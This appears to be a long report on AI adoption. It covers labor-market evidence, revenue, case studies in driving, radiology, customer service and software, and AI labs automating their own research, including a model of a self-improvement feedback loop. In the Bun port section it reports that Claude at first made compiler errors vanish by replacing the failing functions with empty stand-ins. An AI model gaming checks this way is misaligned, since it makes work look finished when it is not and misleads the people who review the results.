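Work itself had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as reviewing its output or writing rules for its use. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and provided training, 93% of workers had tried chatbots, and 19% of users saved more than an hour a day. At workplaces that did none of these things, about 40% of workers had used one at work.

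Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to the early part of the J-curve, when firms invest in training and oversight before they see returns. The comparison is reasonable, but their data can't test it. They had firms' financial results only up to 2022, so they could not see whether output had risen. A firm that produced 5% more with the same staff at the same wages would have looked unchanged in their data. Their records also stop in December 2024, before most firms could use capable agents.

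### The gap in jobs for young workers

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a fixed group of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations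 still grew by about 4%.

When the original study appeared in August 2025, critics offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to the technology industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have reasonable answers to both. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

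They are less able to dismiss some other problems. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, so something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, though this is hard to settle because AI may affect educated workers most. More and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that their estimates have become more sensitive to how they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

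In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no greater at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that didn't. If AI were replacing these workers, firms that used it more should have cut back more. AI might still be responsible if employers stopped hiring because they expected it to improve, whether or not they had adopted it. The American gap has also kept growing since the Danish data ended. Even so, comparing adopting and non-adopting firms tests AI's role more directly, and so far that comparison suggests AI isn't the cause.

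In payroll data across 72 American industries, Esposito and Zhang found no clear relationship up to early 2026 between exposure to language models and jobs lost at existing workplaces or gained at new ones. In their economic model, a sudden 50% improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, which would have been visible. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by about 0.2%. Payroll totals are therefore good evidence against a sudden shock of that size, but they can't distinguish a gradual effect from none.

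### What AI companies' records add

AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorts conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user learns from Claude or works through the task with it.

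Automation rose to about half of chatbot conversations by August 2025, overtaking augmentation for the first time, and made up 77% of use by businesses that connected Claude to their own software. By February 2026, augmentation was ahead again, at 53% of chatbot conversations, according to PPC Land. Automation also fell sharply in the business data, partly because Anthropic changed how it classified the work.

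These labels describe how people used Claude in a conversation and don't show what happened to their jobs. If an office worker tells Claude to write a letter and then sends it, Anthropic counts this as automation, although the worker is still employed and has only had help with one task. So the 77% does not mean that AI replaced workers in three quarters of business uses. This also weakens one of the arguments about young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude for automation, but they used Anthropic's labels to identify those occupations.

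The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of chatbot use in February 2026. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of use, down from 24% three months earlier. This may be because people were finding more uses for the chatbot, but programmers were also moving to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts separately. Business use had become more concentrated by November 2025, when the ten most common tasks made up 32% of use, up from 28% in the previous edition of Anthropic's report (Anthropic, 2026).

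Some of the apparent concentration comes from how conversations are classified. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are labelled "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A lawyer who edits a contract is doing legal work, but software that processes the conversation without data on the user's occupation can label it only as editing.

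Use also differs greatly between countries. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the gap had widened slightly, with the top 20 countries' share of use per person rising from 45% to 48%. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for older technologies, which reached poor countries progressively sooner but remained less used there. These figures cover only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so they cannot show whether China uses AI more or less than America does.

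### Shallow use and steep revenue

OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024. Revenue should be a better guide to how much people value AI, and it has grown much faster than the hours of use reported in surveys. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualized revenue above $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

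None of these figures is audited. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what a growing company earned over the past year. But the growth is probably real. Carollo and colleagues found that companies producing AI models already accounted for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output.

Heavy users probably explain much of the difference. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer, about twenty times the level nine months earlier. Revenue from such a customer grows without any new adopters, so a survey of whether people use AI would record no change. At $856 a month, about six million developers would provide $65 billion a year. Few companies spend that much per developer, but the calculation shows that a group this small could produce most of the revenue.

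Surveys designed to measure how AI assists workers are also poor at detecting where it replaces them. Bick and colleagues ask people how many of their own hours involve AI. If an agent answers customers' emails overnight, no employee spends any hours using it, so the survey misses work that the firm is paying for. That spending would appear in AI vendors' revenue, and the substitution might appear in employment data, which makes payroll studies more important as agents improve.

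Unreported use explains less, because workers who hide their AI use from their employer often use free or cheap chatbots, which earn AI companies little money. It does help account for the low figures in business surveys.

If both recent figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals less than half a percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from other countries. AI's clearest effects on the national statistics so far come from building it. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centers pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that price increases linked to AI raised overall inflation.

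### Slow use or slow effects

The number of people who have started using AI has grown quickly, so the claim that use spreads slowly is wrong by that measure. Nearly half of American workers use AI for their jobs less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The PC took about three times as long to reach that share.

Whether the intensity of AI use fits the slow-diffusion model depends on how one extrapolates from less than two years of data. AI assisted 6.3% of work hours in the spring of 2026. If that share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all hours in about 35 years, roughly as long as electrification took. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will take about eight years. There is too little data to tell which projection is closer, and improvements in agents could make both too slow.

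The evidence that effects lag behind use is stronger, because it comes from surveys of executives, Danish pay records and American payrolls, which have different weaknesses. The young-worker gap is the main possible exception, but total employment in exposed occupations kept growing, however much of the gap AI caused. Still, calling this a lag assumes that the effects will eventually arrive, and these data would look much the same if AI's benefits stayed small.

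The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predict, on average, that over three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

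## Case reports from driving, radiology, customer service and software

Machines can take over much of the work in an occupation without the change showing up in national statistics, which also provide little evidence of what kept machines out of other occupations. Prominent people expected AI to take over driving, radiology, customer service and software within a few years. AI now drives taxis in 13 American metropolitan areas, while hospitals struggle to find enough radiologists.

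These four cases are not a random sample. Radiology is a famous case because a prediction about it failed, and companies tend to publicize automation that went well. Much of the evidence is also self-reported. Waymo employees wrote the main study of Waymo's safety, Klarna released many of its figures while preparing to go public, and the engineer who described the Bun port works for the company that made the AI he used. Such cases can show that a use of AI is possible and what delayed it, but not how often firms succeed.

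### Driving

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entrant drove about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six completed a mock city course with traffic. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

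Google's project became Waymo, which opened a service with nobody in the driver's seat to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. That was about three years later than Brin had predicted, and the delay was much longer for most of the country. Once the service worked, it spread faster. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026), and it had added seven of its ten cities within the previous year. Launches in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September brought it to 13 metropolitan areas. It keeps its exact fleet sizes secret (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). Waymo is still small compared with Uber, which provides more than a million rides an hour. Uber takes less than half an hour to provide as many rides as Waymo gave in a week in March.

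Most of the delay with driverless cars came before there was a product to adopt. Passengers do not have to learn a skill or reorganize anything to use a driverless taxi, so for them it is close to a drop-in replacement for a taxi with a driver. Driving is good evidence that a safe machine can take decades to develop, but not that customers will be slow to use it.

In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimated rates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

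Deaths are too rare for that much driving to show whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers on this measure. Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night would have needed about 12 years to drive that far. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, a pace that would cover the distance in about two years.

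Waymo has to file data with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service and publishes the data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in seven quarters. That rate includes any contact, however minor, so it is not comparable with police statistics on human drivers.

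According to the same filings, Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each of these took five minutes, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day, for a service that gave some 44,000 rides a day. Remote staff therefore cannot be doing most of the driving, though Waymo also needs people on call and others to clean, charge and recover the cars.

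Regulators approve driverless cars one area at a time. In August the California commission approved service across 18 counties, and Waymo said it would expand into them gradually. Texas makes expansion easier by barring its cities from regulating driverless cars. Service can also be narrower than the approval suggests. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026. Federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stalled cars that police or firefighters have to move.

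Waymo also has to pay for cars that may sit idle. In the third quarter, 47.9% of its California miles carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing to open new areas.

### Radiology

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. He allowed that it might take ten years, and about ten have now passed.

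Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. Most do a narrow task, such as moving a suspected stroke to the top of the queue or measuring a lung nodule. A radiologist normally still reads the scan and signs the report.

Yet American hospitals wanted more radiologists than before, the opposite of what Hinton's advice implied. Mousa found that training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase was modest, closer to 10%.

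One explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital would still need 64% as many radiologists to handle the same number of scans. The number of scans would have to rise by about 56% to keep all the current radiologists busy, which is plausible over a decade or two because doctors order more scans when results come back faster.

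Checking the AI's reading instead of doing the reading also saves less time in radiology than similar checking does in many jobs. To be sure that the software has not missed a tumor, a radiologist has to look at the whole image, which is most of the work of reading it. The reliability threshold applies here because when checking takes nearly as much work as the task, there is little reason to use AI unless it can work alone. Before it can, a regulator has to approve it, an insurer has to pay for it and someone has to accept liability for a missed cancer.

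An older technology shows that hospitals can adopt software quickly when somebody pays them to. In 1998 American regulators approved a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. By 2010 about three quarters of mammograms involved such software. But a large 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues found that it had not made diagnosis more accurate.

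Newer software has done better in places that organize the work differently. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In a trial with about 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, AI sorted the images by risk so that only one radiologist had to read most of them. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers. The United States can't reduce readings this way because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, so there is no second reading to remove.

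Some tools already read the easiest images without a radiologist. In 2022 the company Oxipit received European certification for software that can report a chest X-ray on its own if it is highly confident that nothing is wrong.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Swedish trial partly supports him, although it reduced the number of readings rather than the number of radiologists.

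### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, launched a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology in early 2024. According to OpenAI, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot seemed to have changed how Klarna hired, except for engineers.

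In May 2025 Klarna returned to hiring human agents after service quality fell and customers became dissatisfied, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted to Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered quality. The reversal was small, though critics of AI often cite it. Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that the new program, in which agents log in from home when Klarna needs them, had only two people at the time.

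Klarna kept using the chatbot, and by November 2025 it claimed that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025) pointed out that customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. But Klarna's active users had grown by 32% over the same year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. That saving is much smaller than replacing 853 people suggests, and AI may not have caused all of it.

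The claims about quality are harder to assess. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that many of the questions were simple and repetitive, and that the chatbot gave generic answers to complicated ones. If the chatbot gets the easier questions, its satisfaction scores should be higher than the human agents' scores, so equal scores could mean that its service is worse. Easier questions could also help explain the fall from 11 minutes to two. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which could mean that more customers got a correct answer the first time or that more gave up.

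Leggett also wondered how much Klarna's preparations for its stock market listing had influenced its account of the savings. Similar caution applies to the fall in its headcount, from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026. Klarna credits AI for much of this, but it had laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released.

Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 within two years, so his forecast implies that it will keep replacing roughly half the people who leave. In February he told Reuters that more and more of the remaining jobs would be about human relationships (CNA, *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth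 hikes costs*, 2026).

Other firms have had mixed results too. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped it cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so it has a reason to describe them as a success. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an automated phone system and planned to cut 45 customer service jobs, but it reversed the plan in August 2025. The bank's union said calls had been increasing, and the bank admitted it had made a mistake.

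Customer service comes closest to the fast case, since AI took over a large share of Klarna's customer conversations within weeks. But Klarna still needed people for the rest, and it learned from its customers how much it could safely automate.

### Software

In January 2026, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could replace software engineers within six to 12 months, according to Entrepreneur. Six months later, in July, the programmer Jarred Sumner published a striking account of AI doing a large software project.

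Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using about 50 AI workflows that one engineer supervised. At peak, 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once.

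Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices, far less than three such salaries. However, he says his team would never have done the port by hand, because it would have had to stop other work for a year, so the AI didn't take anyone's job.

Automatic checks made the port possible:

- The old program was an exact specification. For any input, the new version had to do what the old one did.
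- Bun already had tests with more than a million individual checks. They were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions.
- The Rust compiler, which turns code into a program, rejects many kinds of mistakes. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflows used them as a list of things to fix.
- For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. They saw the changes but not the author's reasoning.

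Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and adjusting the workflows. At first, Claude got rid of some compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop it. Early on, copies of Claude also interfered with one another's files.

Sumner also lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, meaning things that worked before the port and broke afterward. One came from a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Nineteen is few for a program of this size, and he says the new version also fixes 128 old bugs.

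Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that he used an unreleased Anthropic model. Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed part of Sumner's account by inspecting the version of Claude Code on his own computer. It contained the Rust version of Bun, so Anthropic was distributing it to customers. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, recalls Sumner rushing into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. Kelley also has a stake, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in his language.

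Few software projects start with such complete checks. The most similar are other ports and attempts to make a program faster without changing what it does. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with and has to decide what the product should do. Many companies want to replace old programs, but these often have few tests, and sometimes nobody remembers why they behave as they do.

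AI could make the right conditions more common. An agent could run an old payroll system on thousands of past cases, record the results and use them as tests for its replacement. The tests would catch differences between the two systems, but they would also preserve the old one's mistakes, and someone would have to decide which to keep. A company might find this worthwhile for a system it had put off replacing for twenty years.

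### Features that predict quick replacement

| | Driving | Radiology | Customer service | Porting Bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad error | Death | Death | Usually a refund or a lost customer | Usually a crash and a repair |
| Checking | Slow, because serious crashes are rare | Nearly as much work as reading the scan | Partial, since unhappy customers may just leave | Mostly automatic |
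| Legal approval to work alone | Needed | Needed | Generally not needed | Not needed |
| New physical equipment | Cars, depots and chargers | Very little | None | None |
| One task or many | Mostly one | Many | Many short ones | One large one |
| Speed | 16 years from DARPA's first race to a public service | No general replacement after ten years | Two thirds of chats in a month | 11 days |

In driving and radiology, the two slow cases, errors can kill people and the AI needs legal approval to work alone. Neither is true of customer service or software, the two quick cases. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of danger and legal approval, especially since legislators require approval largely because errors are dangerous. The cases also start from different points. The 16 years for driving include the invention of the technology, whereas Klarna and Sumner began with models that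 already worked.

Physical equipment seems to matter less to AI adoption than one might expect. Radiologists already work on digital images, so AI needs almost no new machinery to read them, yet it has replaced very few radiologists. Waymo increased its rides tenfold in under two years, even though it has to buy and maintain every car. Equipment probably limits how fast a service can grow more than whether it can replace people.

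The effect of a capable AI on a job depends partly on whether the job is one task or many. A taxi passenger mainly needs the driving, so a self-driving car removes the driver. A hospital with software that reads scans still needs someone to do the work that fills the other 64% of a radiologist's time. By this reasoning, a long-haul trucker who also secures loads and deals with customers should be harder to replace than a taxi driver, even if motorway driving is easier than city driving.

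Adoption may depend most on whether a firm can easily separate the cases AI can handle from those it can't. Klarna's chatbot can pass a difficult customer to a person, and Waymo's cars can stop and request help. Most radiology departments cannot yet sort scans this way, because deciding that a scan is easy requires reading it. The Swedish trial succeeded by having AI do the sorting. Where firms can sort cases, AI can take over much of the work while it is still too unreliable to do all of it.

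Quick replacement is therefore most likely where errors do little harm, someone can easily check the result, no law requires a human, and difficult cases are easy to hand back to a person. Translation and copywriting often meet these conditions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name both among the few occupations that had already seen substantial job losses by 2025. The speed should vary even within translation, because a shop translating product descriptions into Polish can tolerate an awkward sentence, while a drug company translating dosage instructions will probably keep paying a person to check them.

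## AI laboratories as adopters of their own systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face few of the barriers that keep radiologists reading scans. Their work is already digital, no law requires a person to write their code, and they get each new model before anyone else. Drawing on a July 2025 workshop that included staff from leading AI companies, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe two more advantages in *When AI Builds AI*. Researchers who build a model know which tasks suit it, and they tend to test and adapt models on the work they know best, which is AI research.

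These companies should therefore adopt AI about as quickly as anyone can. Their adoption could also matter more than anyone else's if, as Aschenbrenner argued, it makes models improve faster. Whether this is happening depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- The share of work is how much of the research AI does.
- The speed of research is how quickly a laboratory completes its projects.
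- The speed of progress is how quickly its models improve.

The companies mostly publish figures on the share of work.

### What the laboratories report

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50% of new code at Google was generated by AI and then approved by engineers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts Anthropic's share at less than 5% before the company released a preview of Claude Code. These percentages give a long, routine file more weight than a short change that took a week to work out.

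Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It placed more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

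Such a scale can exaggerate change. If a slight improvement moves AI from just below AL4 to just above it on a task, the whole task counts as newly led by AI, even if the researcher saves only a few more minutes. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

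OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes OpenAI's definition of the term as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and the deadline, and judged for itself that it had succeeded.

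OpenAI's agents still need a lot of human help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, and researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Results also vary greatly with the type of work. TechRadar reported in November that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

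All these figures come from companies with a stake in how outsiders read them. Evidence of rapid automation may impress investors, while evidence of human control may help with regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories are still best placed to measure automation, because outsiders would have to infer it from much less reliable signals. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could eventually provide a check on the company's figures.

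### Why AI's share can rise without faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days: three to write code, four to run experiments on a limited number of chips, and three to choose the idea and interpret the results. If AI goes from writing none of the code to writing all of it instantly, the project still takes seven days, so research is only about 43% faster.

Toner and colleagues call this bottleneck problem the Amdahl's law model, after its counterpart in computing. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

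Chips are another constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If researchers need those experiments to find out which ideas work, faster coding could leave more experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but Help Net Security notes that they also had more computing power, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

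Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Demirer and colleagues found that a similar increase in lines of code on GitHub came with only a small increase in releases. Nobody has published a comparable count of finished research projects at Anthropic.

Faster research may still not speed up progress much if agents work mainly on easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. The robot could pick most of the apples this week and still leave people to climb for the rest. An index like Anthropic's would record a large increase in AI's share without showing how many easy improvements remained.

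The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an independent test of this kind of work. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated very roughly that each 1% improvement took people 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models started from a highly optimized version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small gains. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but leading laboratories have presumably found most of the easy improvements to their own systems too.

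The gap between doing the work and advancing the research is even wider in more open-ended projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, and so did very well by share of work, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often this happens.

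Evidence on the speed of progress is limited. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, which does not rule out a smaller one. Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. OpenAI's later figures make this harder to believe, since the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed without help doubled between March and October. Naam may have been looking at different tasks, however, and improvement at research tasks does not prove that the next model will arrive sooner.

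Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. At its recent pace, Anthropic could pass that threshold within a year. A sustained increase in the speed of progress would be a much better reason to reconsider.

### When the feedback loop sustains itself

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, but a loop can be real and still too weak to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it would have to be. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory stopped adding people and chips, and they follow one improvement around the loop:

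1. Researchers find a better algorithm, so a given amount of computing power produces a more capable model.
2. The more capable model makes research more productive.
3. More productive research yields further improvements in algorithms.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three links:

loop strength = capability gained from better algorithms × research effort gained from capability × algorithmic improvement gained from research effort

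Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1, because each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If the product is below 1, successive improvements get smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the link from research effort to algorithmic efficiency by comparing how fast each has grown. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much computing power for the same result. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Because effort and efficiency have grown at about the same rate, the estimated value of the link is 1.

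The estimate of how algorithmic efficiency affects capability uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The estimated coefficient of 6.5 implies that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score (6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1).

Almost nobody has measured how much research effort a more capable model adds, so researchers calculate how much it would need to add for the feedback loop between better models and faster research to sustain itself. A seven-point gain in a model's capability score would have to triple research effort, which is about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

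The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a survey for a more recent Anthropic model, engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56.

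Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over more than a year could understate its current value.

The conclusion is less robust than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the required gain would fall to about 7% per point. The table compares both thresholds with several possible productivity gains over the same 16 points. The two lowest gains come from METR's survey of technical workers.

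| Productivity gain from AI | Gain per point | Self-sustaining if algorithms improve 3x a year? | Self-sustaining if they improve 10x a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2% | No | No |
| 2x | 4% | No | No |
| 4x | 9% | No | Yes |
| 12x | 16% | Yes | Yes |

The loop therefore currently looks too weak, unless engineers are right about their own productivity and algorithms are improving unusually fast. Two of the researchers behind the paper, writing for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

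A laboratory's research can also speed up without a self-sustaining loop of improvements. In the simplest model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), raising the basic productivity of research makes progress faster but does not change whether improvements amplify one another. Evidence that AI helps researchers is therefore not enough to predict explosive progress.

Even if the loop did become strong enough, it might not stay that way. AI could be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and some algorithms have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses chips at 50% efficiency, which can at most become twice as efficient. Progress would then speed up and stall until AI could also improve the other algorithms.

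### Whether slow adoption elsewhere holds back the laboratories

The feedback loop weakens the slow-diffusion model's claim about capability, since a hospital's reluctance to use AI does not directly slow an experiment at OpenAI. But laboratories must pay for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power. If progress continues to require more computing power, even small obstacles to selling AI would slow the laboratories down. Investors currently provide much of the money, so laboratories can spend more than they earn from customers for a while, though probably not for decades.

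AI systems that get better at AI research may not get better at other work. Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants expected skill at AI research to carry over to most other fields, while others thought AI would need costly data and practice in each one. Laboratories have plenty of data about their own research but much less about how a factory or an insurer operates. If the second group is right, AI research could become highly automated well before the economy changes much.

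### What this implies for ordinary firms

Researchers at OpenAI changed how they worked within months. A chart that Willison reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay, rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Three quarters of the increase came after early July. Willison's best guess is that employees had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model could account for part of the rise, but if Willison is right, people who already know how to use coding agents can start using a better model heavily within weeks.

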